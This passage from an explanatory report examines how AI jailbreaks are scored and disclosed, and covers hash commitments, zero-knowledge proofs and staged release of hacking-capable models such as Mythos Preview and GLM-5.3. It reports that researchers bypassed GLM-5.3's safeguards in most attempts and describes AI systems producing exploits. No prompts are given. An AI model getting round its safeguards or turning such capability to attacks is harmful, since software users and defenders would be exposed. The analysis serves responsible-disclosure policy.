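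CNAS is also more precise about publication, because its diffusion axis separates an openly published technique from an openly published prompt, whereas Anthropic's draft gives the full score to anything already public. The distinction matters to a finder who wants to explain a weakness without releasing a prompt that anyone can paste. But CNAS gives no points or levels, so two people who agree about a jailbreak on every axis could still disagree about its overall severity.

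0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a company that runs a bug bounty for AI models, does have a formula. It produces a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × range of subjects + 0.3 × danger of the answers)

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a jailbreak gets 0.5 for both range and danger. If it works on models from one of five vendors, and on two of ten models in total, it scores 3.8. If it works on all of them, it scores 7.0. On Anthropic's scale, working on more companies' models wouldn't raise the score, and might lower it if each company counts the others' models as existing tools. 0DIN's formula doesn't account for publication, so a secret jailbreak and a published one can score the same.

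OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing a broader system called AIVSS, which also covers problems such as poisoned training data and misaligned agents. Resilient Cyber describes AIVSS as the most natural place for a jailbreak scale, but the author is one of AIVSS's founding members.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, published the newest proposal in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes, which suggests that the large developers may be settling on similar measures.

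### Should developers grade their own jailbreaks?

Resilient Cyber objects that a scale run by the companies whose models it grades will lack credibility. In the Fable 5 case, for example, Anthropic had a model to put back on sale, and it ran the test that found a jailbreak of its own model to be minor. The rule against lowering a level gives only partial protection, because a lenient assessor can choose low scores to begin with. An independent evaluator could score the same jailbreak and publish any disagreement, but would need access to the jailbreak.

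In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set up a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. If that body graded jailbreaks, a company could no longer decide alone that a jailbreak was minor and would have to convince its competitors. But all three would share an interest in avoiding another suspension.

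CNAS proposes that the government assess jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test variants on models from across the industry and judge their severity. They would also share information within the government and decide when and how to allow publication. Each month, they would meet developers to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

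A government team could test one jailbreak on every company's model, which the person who found it may not be allowed to do. Four companies would also find it harder to excuse themselves by pointing at one another. CNAS's choice of the NSA is awkward, though, because the agency would also help decide when the public hears about jailbreaks. The NSA kept EternalBlue secret for years because it was useful, and it might find a supply of working jailbreaks useful too.

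For now, Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards for testing, and join a vulnerability clearinghouse created under a June 2026 executive order. These commitments give officials more information, but they don't establish who makes the final decision about how severe a jailbreak is.

Agreement between the government and Anthropic on a severity score might not have prevented the suspension. By CNAS's account, the government acted because Anthropic did not respond quickly enough, so the two also needed to agree on what response each severity level requires. Anthropic commits to starting preliminary measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, but sets no deadlines for the lower levels. CNAS suggests strengthening the systems attackers are likely to target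 and lists possible responses, including a patch, identity checks and a complete shutdown, but doesn't specify how severe a jailbreak must be to justify each response.

### What a single score leaves out

In software security, severity scores have already proved a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws by CVSS severity score alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a method that considers factors such as whether attackers are already using a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to the internet.

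Anthropic's axes don't cover where a model is deployed or whether anyone is using the jailbreak. The same jailbreak does far less damage on a customer-service chatbot than on an agent that controls a company's servers, and only the company that deployed the model knows how it is used. Resilient Cyber expects that most companies won't adjust the rating for their own deployment, because most never did for CVSS. Developers can at least check their own records for signs that anyone is using a jailbreak.

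The CJS scale also covers only cyberattacks and would need changes for use in biology. A jailbreak that works on just one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth, which is reasonable because a patch can make the answer worthless. A jailbreak that reveals only how to make one virus more lethal would be just as narrow, but there is no equivalent of a patch for the people it infects. CNAS's axes apply to any subject, though using them for biology would require the same care.

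A low score may also become inaccurate if someone publishes the jailbreak or finds a second use for it, or if the developer releases a more capable model on which it still works. On the new model, a jailbreak that once produced only what Haiku 4.5 could do might produce something no other model can. Anthropic's draft measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of assessment, but sets no schedule for repeating the assessment. A score should therefore carry its date and the model version, and the developer should repeat the assessment after any of these changes.

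## How can a finding be published without the exploit?

A finder may want to warn people or get credit for the discovery before it is safe to release the exploit. Several techniques let the finder publish only part of the finding, and they differ in what outsiders can check and what attackers can use.

| Technique | What outsiders can check straight away | What it still gives away |
|---|---|---|
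| Announcing that a flaw exists | Nothing | Where to search, if the finder names the product |
| Describing the class of flaw | Whether the account is plausible | The idea, which may apply to other products |
| Delayed release | Nothing | Everything, but later |
| Access for vetted researchers | Everything, if they are approved | Whatever an approved researcher leaks |
| Hash commitment | Nothing | Almost nothing |
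| Zero-knowledge proof | That the stated result is true | The result, and the fact that someone has a method |

### Announcing only that a flaw exists

Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero has published an early notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. Each notice gives the vendor, the product and the deadline for publishing details. The public list, *Reporting Transparency*, includes a flaw in Apple's "Image Frameworks", reported on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

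Willis (2025) introduced the policy to help companies that build on other companies' products. When a chip maker fixes its driver, phone makers still have to add the fix to their own updates. With an early notice, they know to ask for it. Willis called the notices "an alert, not a blueprint" and denied that they would help attackers.

That is easier to accept for macOS than for a small program. In a forum discussion of the policy, *Project Zero* (2025), the user woodruffw pointed out that a stable open-source project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could concern security. An attacker who knows a fix is coming can examine each one.

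Although the notice itself proves nothing, people believe it because Project Zero has published the details of so many earlier flaws. An unknown researcher who made the same announcement about Larkspur would have no such record.

### Describing the flaw without the target

A finder can also describe the type of flaw without naming the product. When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, therefore discussed some of them only in general terms. One was in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps a cloud company's customers apart when they share a computer. Carlini and colleagues explained the type of programming error and what a malicious customer could do with it, and added that the model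 had failed to turn it into a working exploit.

Readers could judge whether such a flaw was plausible but couldn't confirm that it existed. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Their description also narrowed down which program had the flaw, because they mentioned that it was written in a language meant to prevent this kind of error, and few virtual machine monitors are written in one.

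Jailbreak researchers have likewise explained how their attacks work while withholding the prompts. This protects less than withholding exploit code usually does, because many people who could not write an exploit can write a prompt once they understand the technique.

### Delayed release and vetted access

An embargo is the usual form of delayed release, and it works well if a fix makes the details harmless. When details stay dangerous after the fix, the finder may share them only with vetted researchers.

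Biologists and AI researchers tried to publish a finding about toxins without the exploit. Companies that make custom DNA use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In late 2023, a Microsoft-led team began to study whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat this screening. In computer tests, the tools redesigned toxins such as ricin so that the software often failed to recognise them.

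The team treated the problem as a zero-day. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), the team worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to develop patches for the screening software. It published the work in *Science* in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the patches.

The team also consulted government agencies and outside experts about the data and code. Some wanted everything public so that others could reproduce the work, while others wanted to limit the risk. The team divided the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software, and put a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), in charge of access. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews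 each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.

Under the arrangement, IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also provided an endowment to run the programme permanently. As far as Microsoft Research knows, *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

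If a committee shares the data only with researchers it approves, they can repeat the work, which makes the finding much easier to verify than if it were only announced. But the committee has to judge strangers' intentions, and nobody can recall the data if one approved researcher leaks it.

The team used the same arrangement for a follow-up in July 2026. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four patched screening tools on short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two of the tools reliably detected pieces only 50 DNA letters long, and updated versions of the other two did better than before. Anyone can read these results, but the sequences are available only through IBBIS. The study shows that research can continue while the data stay restricted, but its authors came from Microsoft, IBBIS and organisations that make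 or use screening software, so it doesn't show how easily a stranger can get access.

Wittmann and colleagues also cite laboratory tests on harmless proteins, which suggest that the design tools tested may not be able to make a protein that both works and evades the patched software. If so, the withheld data are less dangerous than they first appeared, and IBBIS may eventually have reason to declassify some of them.

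### A hash commitment, step by step

A finder who wants to prove later that they already had an exploit can publish its hash now, as Anthropic does with its findings. This works because a hash function always gives the same string for the same file, and in practice nobody can find two files that give the same string.

Suppose the researcher who found the Larkspur flaw wants credit for it but also wants to give the hotels time to patch:

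1. The researcher writes a file with the explanation, the exploit code, their own name and a long random number.
2. They run the file through SHA-3, a standard hash function, and get a string that begins 4be19c (an invented value).
3. On 3 March, they post the full string, and nothing else, to a public mailing list that other people archive.
4. They report the flaw privately to the vendor, which releases a patch on 20 April.
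5. On 20 May, they publish the file. Anyone can run it through SHA-3 and compare the result with the string from March.

If the strings match, the researcher had exactly this file by 3 March, because changing even one comma afterwards would have produced a different string.

The random number keeps a rival from guessing the file's contents. Suppose the file contained only the sentence "Larkspur's invoice feature lets strangers read guest records". A rival who suspected something similar could generate 100,000 likely sentences, hash them all within a second or so, and look for a match. If the file also contains a random 128-bit number, the rival has to try each sentence with up to 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

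Carlini and colleagues published hashes for 15 reports and exploits, including attacks on web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. The hashes are 224 bits long, so Anthropic would have needed about 2¹¹² attempts to prepare two documents with the same hash and choose between them later.

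A hash doesn't show that an exploit works, or even that the file contains one. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Readers could detect an empty file, because its hash is well known, but they couldn't detect a page of nonsense until the file was published.

Proving the commitment date also requires an independent copy of the page that lists the hash, for example in a web archive. Anthropic had listed 7,349 hashes on its public ledger by 2 November 2026, but the commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash.

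A dishonest finder could publish hashes of a thousand guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a hash, even when it withdraws the finding. Its committed reports also contain a hash of the proof of concept in place of the code, so it can publish a report, keep the code private and still prove later which code it had. But the report includes steps for reproducing the flaw, so a skilled reader may not need the code.

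### Proving a result without showing it

With a hash, the public has to wait for the reveal, but a zero-knowledge proof can convince people immediately that a statement is true without revealing why.

Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. The friend holds the balls behind their back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You say whether they were swapped. Someone guessing would get 20 answers right in a row only about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰). After 20 correct answers, your friend can be confident that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

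Google's quantum computing team published a proof of this kind in March 2026. Bitcoin and many other systems rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Nobody has built one yet. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (its basic units) could find a user's secret key in about nine minutes. The previous best estimate was nearly 20 times as many qubits.

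They wanted to publish the estimate because people who think the danger is far away will put off the slow move to safer cryptography. They also worried that an estimate without evidence could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. But they didn't want to release the circuits, the exact sequences of operations, because attackers might use them before everyone had switched. They noted that the quantum researcher Scott Aaronson had recently wavered between total secrecy and full openness.

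The proof covers the step in the attack that requires the most computation, which is adding two points on the curve. Google wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, runs it on 9,024 test cases, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and operations. An ordinary computer can run these tests because the circuit uses only operations that are easy to simulate. Google then used a zero-knowledge virtual machine to prove that the program had accepted a circuit of the stated size. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

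Google couldn't choose easy test cases, because the program generates them from the circuit itself. A circuit that gave a wrong answer 1% of the time would have a 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ chance of passing all 9,024 tests, which is less than 1 in 10³⁹. One that was wrong 0.1% of the time would pass about once in 8,000 tries, but the attack still works when errors are rare.

Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that their proof reveals two facts about the circuit's design, both of which experts would have expected. The cryptography firm Symbolic Software (2026) called the approach reasonable in principle for a disclosure problem with "no good precedent".

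The proof also depends on the program that checks the circuit. In April, the security firm Trail of Bits forged a proof that Google's original verification code accepted. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that bugs in the program let the firm hide operations from the count and break a rule that every quantum circuit must obey. The forged proof was for a circuit with fewer qubits than Google's and, supposedly, none of the most resource-intensive operations. Google fixed the bugs, and its own result still stands. But anyone who accepted the original proof had been trusting faulty code, and Trail of Bits could find the faults only because Google had published the program.

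### A secret that lasted two months

On 1 June 2026, a French researcher published circuits that nearly matched the ones Google had withheld. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and slightly fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Schrottenloher also released his code, following the field's usual practice of making results fully reproducible.

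Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the original improvement, wasn't surprised. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) admits that the team had already published the main idea. Four months before releasing the proof, the team had described a way to multiply numbers with fewer qubits for a different algorithm. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of point addition, so anyone who read the earlier papers could apply the method there.

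Gidney thinks such proofs would fail even without this slip. Few people work on quantum computing, so announcing a secret improvement can greatly increase the number who look for it. Those people would also know that a solution exists, which often helps in finding it. And if a machine that could run the attack already existed, criminals could learn from the proof whom to threaten for the details. He concludes, "We should just publish openly."

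Google's announcement did attract attention. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which people work with AI agents to improve the same kind of circuit. Justin Drake, a co-author of Google's paper, helped organise the contest. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), which covers open research on the same problem, analyses a submission that uses 825 qubits, compared with 1,175 in Google's smallest circuit for this step. However, a circuit with fewer qubits often needs more operations.

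Gidney's conclusion is convincing for quantum attacks, where two months of secrecy hardly matter if the fix takes years. A two-month delay would have been enough for PHP, whose embargo lasted about that long. But the people who found the PHP vulnerability could show the exploit to the maintainers. They would have needed a zero-knowledge proof only to convince people they couldn't trust with the exploit, such as the public.

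A jailbreak would be harder to prove this way. The checking program would have to run the model, whose parameters the developer usually keeps secret, and then decide whether the answer was dangerous. Experts sometimes disagree about that, and an automatic grader can be fooled.

### The unilateralist's curse

Withholding an exploit works only if everyone who has it withholds it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose ten people independently find the Larkspur exploit and it would be best if nobody published it. If each has a 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that somebody publishes is about 65%. Even if all ten are careful and well-meaning, whether the exploit gets published depends on the person who is most optimistic about publishing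 it.

The figure holds only if the ten make their mistakes independently. If they all learned from the same people and reason alike, the risk could be closer to 10%. The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a publication, because the most pessimistic person then decides.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position talk to one another before acting. If they can't, each should consider what the others' silence means. A finder's decision to publish matters only if nobody else has published, which suggests that the others may have seen a reason not to. Finders can also defer to a vote or to an institution that decides for the group. If the ten vote and publish only when at least six are in favour, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 65% to about 0.015%. But a vote would also block a useful publication if only a few of them recognised its value.

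All of this is harder for real exploits, because a finder rarely knows who else has found the same flaw. If nobody has published it, others may have found it and decided not to publish, or nobody else may have found it. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can help, since it may receive several reports of the same flaw and can put the finders in touch.

Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, urged other teams to use zero-knowledge proofs too. Schrottenloher published his circuits anyway, and that one decision ended the secrecy. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse only if publishing was a mistake. It may not have been, since Gidney, who had helped keep the secret, congratulated him.

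### What withholding costs

Withholding an exploit can hide weak work. If a paper reports that a jailbreak succeeds 90% of the time but doesn't include the prompts, readers can't tell whether the authors left out failures or counted useless answers as successes. Publishing a hash of the prompts before the experiment would prevent the authors from swapping them afterwards, but somebody would still have to run the prompts to confirm the rate.

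An outsider can check the withheld details under a confidentiality agreement. Carlini and colleagues had security contractors review 198 of the model's vulnerability reports, and the contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model to 89% of them. This is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, although Anthropic hired the contractors.

A finder who withholds the details may also lose credit. A hash can establish who had a result first, but researchers get much of their credit when others build on their work. Trail of Bits observes that the papers with the greatest impact are usually ones others can replicate. Gidney had his improvement about a year before Schrottenloher's paper appeared, but other people could use only Schrottenloher's version.

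Withholding details also hurts defenders who don't receive them. Anthropic initially required the roughly 50 organisations with access to Mythos Preview to sign agreements not to share what they found, so a company outside the group could have been running software that a member already knew was vulnerable. In May 2026, Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Anthropic had loosened these terms. Trail of Bits argues that a zero-knowledge proof can show that patching is important but can't replace eventually publishing the details, because defenders use them too.

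### What AI research bodies ask of authors

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and universities, published six recommendations on responsible publication in 2021. It asks researchers to openly discuss the possible consequences of their work. It asks research leaders to review those consequences early in a project and to praise people who point out risks. It also asks conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer review, and to set up a separate review for papers that raise serious concerns. The recommendations are voluntary and don't specify which details an author should withhold.

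NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist. In the 2025 version, they state whether the paper discusses potential harms and, if they release data or models with a high risk of misuse, what safeguards they have put in place. They also state whether they provide code and data so that others can reproduce the results, but they may answer no if they give a reason. An author can therefore withhold jailbreak prompts and still follow the rules.

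In 2025, USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, required authors to share their code and data or justify withholding them. Authors also had to discuss the ethics of their work, including what they had done to get any newly found vulnerability fixed.

A conference can reject a paper that breaks its rules, but the authors can still post it online. Someone who shares a jailbreak on social media never has to fill in a checklist.

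## When should the AI model itself be held back?

An exploit for Larkspur works against one program, but an AI model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities can write new exploits for as long as someone runs it. Releasing such a model is like publishing many exploits, most of which nobody has written yet. Its developer therefore has to decide whether, when and to whom to release it, as a finder does with an exploit. The usual compromise is staged release, in which a few trusted parties get the model first and others get it later.

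### What a head start buys

A developer that holds back a model can only delay attackers, because rivals will eventually build a similar one. The delay is useful if defenders use the model in the meantime to find and fix the flaws that attackers would find with it.

Suppose Larkspur's vendor gets a model 145 days before attackers have anything as good, roughly the lead Anthropic's Mythos Preview had over a freely downloadable rival. The vendor takes 30 days to search its program, 30 days to check the results and 14 days to write a patch, which leaves 71 days for hotels to install it. If half the unpatched hotels install it every 30 days, about 19% are still vulnerable when attackers catch up. If the patch takes 60 days to write, 56% are still vulnerable, and if it takes 90, attackers catch up before the patch is ready.

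The head start also helps only if the defenders' model and the attackers' model find the same flaws. If flaws are as plentiful as Rescorla's study suggested, defenders could fix everything their model finds and still leave many others for attackers. The duplicates among Anthropic's findings suggest that similar models find some of the same flaws, but nobody has measured how large the overlap is.

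### GPT-2, a delay with little to fix

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write text but had no hacking ability. It announced the model on 14 February but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, while researchers at four institutions studied how people might misuse the model. It released the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November.

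Other people tried to replicate the full model before OpenAI released it. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had done so and would publish the result, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone could therefore download a comparable model about eleven weeks before the original was available.

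In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that its detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. Critics thought the delay had mainly brought OpenAI publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine learning research at Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and making its work harder to reproduce. The lack of strong evidence of misuse is consistent with both views, because the delay may have prevented harm or the model may have posed little risk.

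Defenders could also do little with the delay beyond building detectors and warning the public, because GPT-2 exposed no flaws for anyone to repair. Each vulnerability a hacking model finds, by contrast, is a specific mistake that a programmer can correct.

### LLaMA, a limited release that lasted a week

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the parameters to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone on 4chan, an anonymous forum, posted a link to the files. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but people were also sharing the files directly with one another. By mid-March, programmers had the smallest version running on laptops. Meta kept approving applicants, and in July it let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

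Meta had sent each approved researcher a complete copy, so one leak permanently ended the restriction. A developer can avoid this by keeping the model on servers it controls and letting partners send requests to it. If a partner breaks the rules, the developer can cut off access.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine they could connect to. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

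Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave model access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defence, such as searching their own code and open-source projects for flaws or staging practice attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

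The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by late May, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

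Tech Brew, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the partners themselves had asked for the terms that initially stopped them from sharing findings. A bank, for example, has good reason to keep its flaws from competitors. But US Representative Josh Gottheimer objected in a letter that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

Anthropic loosened Project Glasswing's terms in May. Partners can now share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, as long as they follow the usual disclosure norms, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

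In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

### The same model with and without safeguards

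Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, stated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Dianne Penn, who manages its research products, told Fortune (2026) that the company now felt more confident in its safeguards.

A week is a short time to solve a problem that no developer had solved. Perhaps the safeguards were almost finished on 2 June, or perhaps Anthropic decided to accept more risk. FAR.AI's tests in July found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which suggests that the safeguards were strong.

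Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside the restricted Mythos 5, which let the public use the model for ordinary work without its hacking skills. But the restriction is only as strong as Fable 5's safeguards, since a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks would give anyone much of what the Mythos partners have.

In August, Anthropic added a third option, which gives people the model's results without letting them prompt it. Companies can submit code to Claude Security, which scans it with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky because a user can't steer the model towards writing an exploit. The list of flaws is still an information hazard. Anthropic intends the scans for code that customers own, but anyone can copy an open-source program, so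 an attacker with an account might try to scan code they don't own.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access to Mythos and other Claude models. Security professionals have been able to apply for one of these levels since October.

| Level | What it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Confirming vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
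| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks and exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised practice attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Individuals prove who they are with a government photo ID. Companies that apply for Red Team Access also need evidence of real security work, such as a testing accreditation or credit for a published vulnerability. Anthropic works with the US government to review each application for Specialized Access, and is moving the existing Glasswing members to that level.

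### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI launched its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. A week after the Glasswing announcement, it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security tasks, and planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

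OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request to write an exploit for a known flaw in React. The default GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the model builds a vulnerable test server and an exploit to demonstrate the flaw on it.

OpenAI presented its programme as a way to "democratize access". Willison (2026) was sceptical, because people who verified their identity online still had to apply separately for the best tools. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes have since become more alike. Anthropic now also accepts individuals, and both companies release a model with safeguards to everyone and remove some of those safeguards for people they have checked.

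### How long does a head start last?

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find vulnerabilities. On Z.ai's own tests, the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but came third behind them at developing exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Z.ai also staged its release, giving vetted security partners the model two weeks before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks was probably too short to achieve much. In Anthropic's experience with open-source projects, a serious bug takes that long on average to patch after someone has found and reported it.

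Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. Using simple techniques, they got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reported that GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about a free rival, but a gap that small is hard to dismiss.

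Mythos Preview's lead over an open-weight model was therefore a little under five months, plus the weeks when partners had it before the announcement. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and the first open-weight one arrived less than three months later.

Other comparisons give similar figures. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, had about the same hacking skills as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten in 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro took about five months to match Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks.

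Open-weight models' lag in general ability is about as short, averaging four months since January 2026 according to Epoch AI. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Some of these figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, even unintentionally, because its questions circulate online. But the GLM-5.3 and Kimi results came from people trying to make the models attack something, so the shorter estimates seem more realistic for hacking.

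#### Was five months enough?

Companies with their own security staff could fix a lot in five months. Mozilla fixed its 271 Firefox vulnerabilities within weeks. Customers of Claude Security, which then ran on a weaker model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code.

For open-source projects, the head start was too short. Anthropic's two-week average includes only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slowest cases. By early November, almost seven months after the announcement, Anthropic knew of patches for only about an eighth of the flaws it had reported to such projects. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for anyone to download for about two months.

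Attackers with a model like GLM-5.3 can also use late fixes to build exploits. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before users get the finished update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes at this stage into exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the exploits needed only one click from the victim. Defenders who find an old flaw after the head start ends therefore have to get the patch to users much faster than before.

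It isn't clear how much damage has followed. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert considers this a reason not to ban open-weight models. The lack of publicly known attacks is somewhat reassuring, but an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no record with Z.ai, and investigators may not be able to tell which model wrote an exploit.

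### Who is left outside?

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, or at most 0.2% of that number. Critics cited by The Next Web object that this small group sees its weaknesses before everyone else does.

People outside the group still benefit when a partner fixes software they use. Mozilla's patches make Firefox users safer even if those users don't have the model. But a regional hospital may depend on a scheduling program that no partner has examined. Attackers who can get a copy of that program can examine it with GLM-5.3.

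Small open-source projects receive Anthropic's findings but may lack the staff to act on them, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic has since created a $35 million fund of usage credits for organisations that help such projects, and individual maintainers can now apply for Defense Access. However, applications for Mythos-class models opened on 6 October, more than a month after attackers could download GLM-5.3, which was too late to give those maintainers a head start over attackers using it.

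### Power and publicity

A developer that decides who gets a restricted model also decides which companies gain an advantage over their competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI and the French company Mistral offered alternatives to organisations left out, such as European banks.

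A developer also gets publicity by calling its own model too dangerous to release, as critics complained about GPT-2. Anthropic can benefit from that publicity and still be right about the risk. The evidence of danger is much stronger for Mythos Preview than it was for GPT-2. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks, and maintainers have confirmed and fixed flaws that the model found.

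The concern about power is harder to answer. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing, but in October Anthropic was still choosing the members. The US government's role in Specialized Access is a check on the company, though a foreign electric utility may hesitate to tell American officials which of its own systems it wants to attack.

### When the vetting fails

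As with an embargo, each extra organisation with access makes a leak more likely. If each has the same invented 1% chance of giving an outsider access, the chance that at least one of 200 organisations does so is about 87%.

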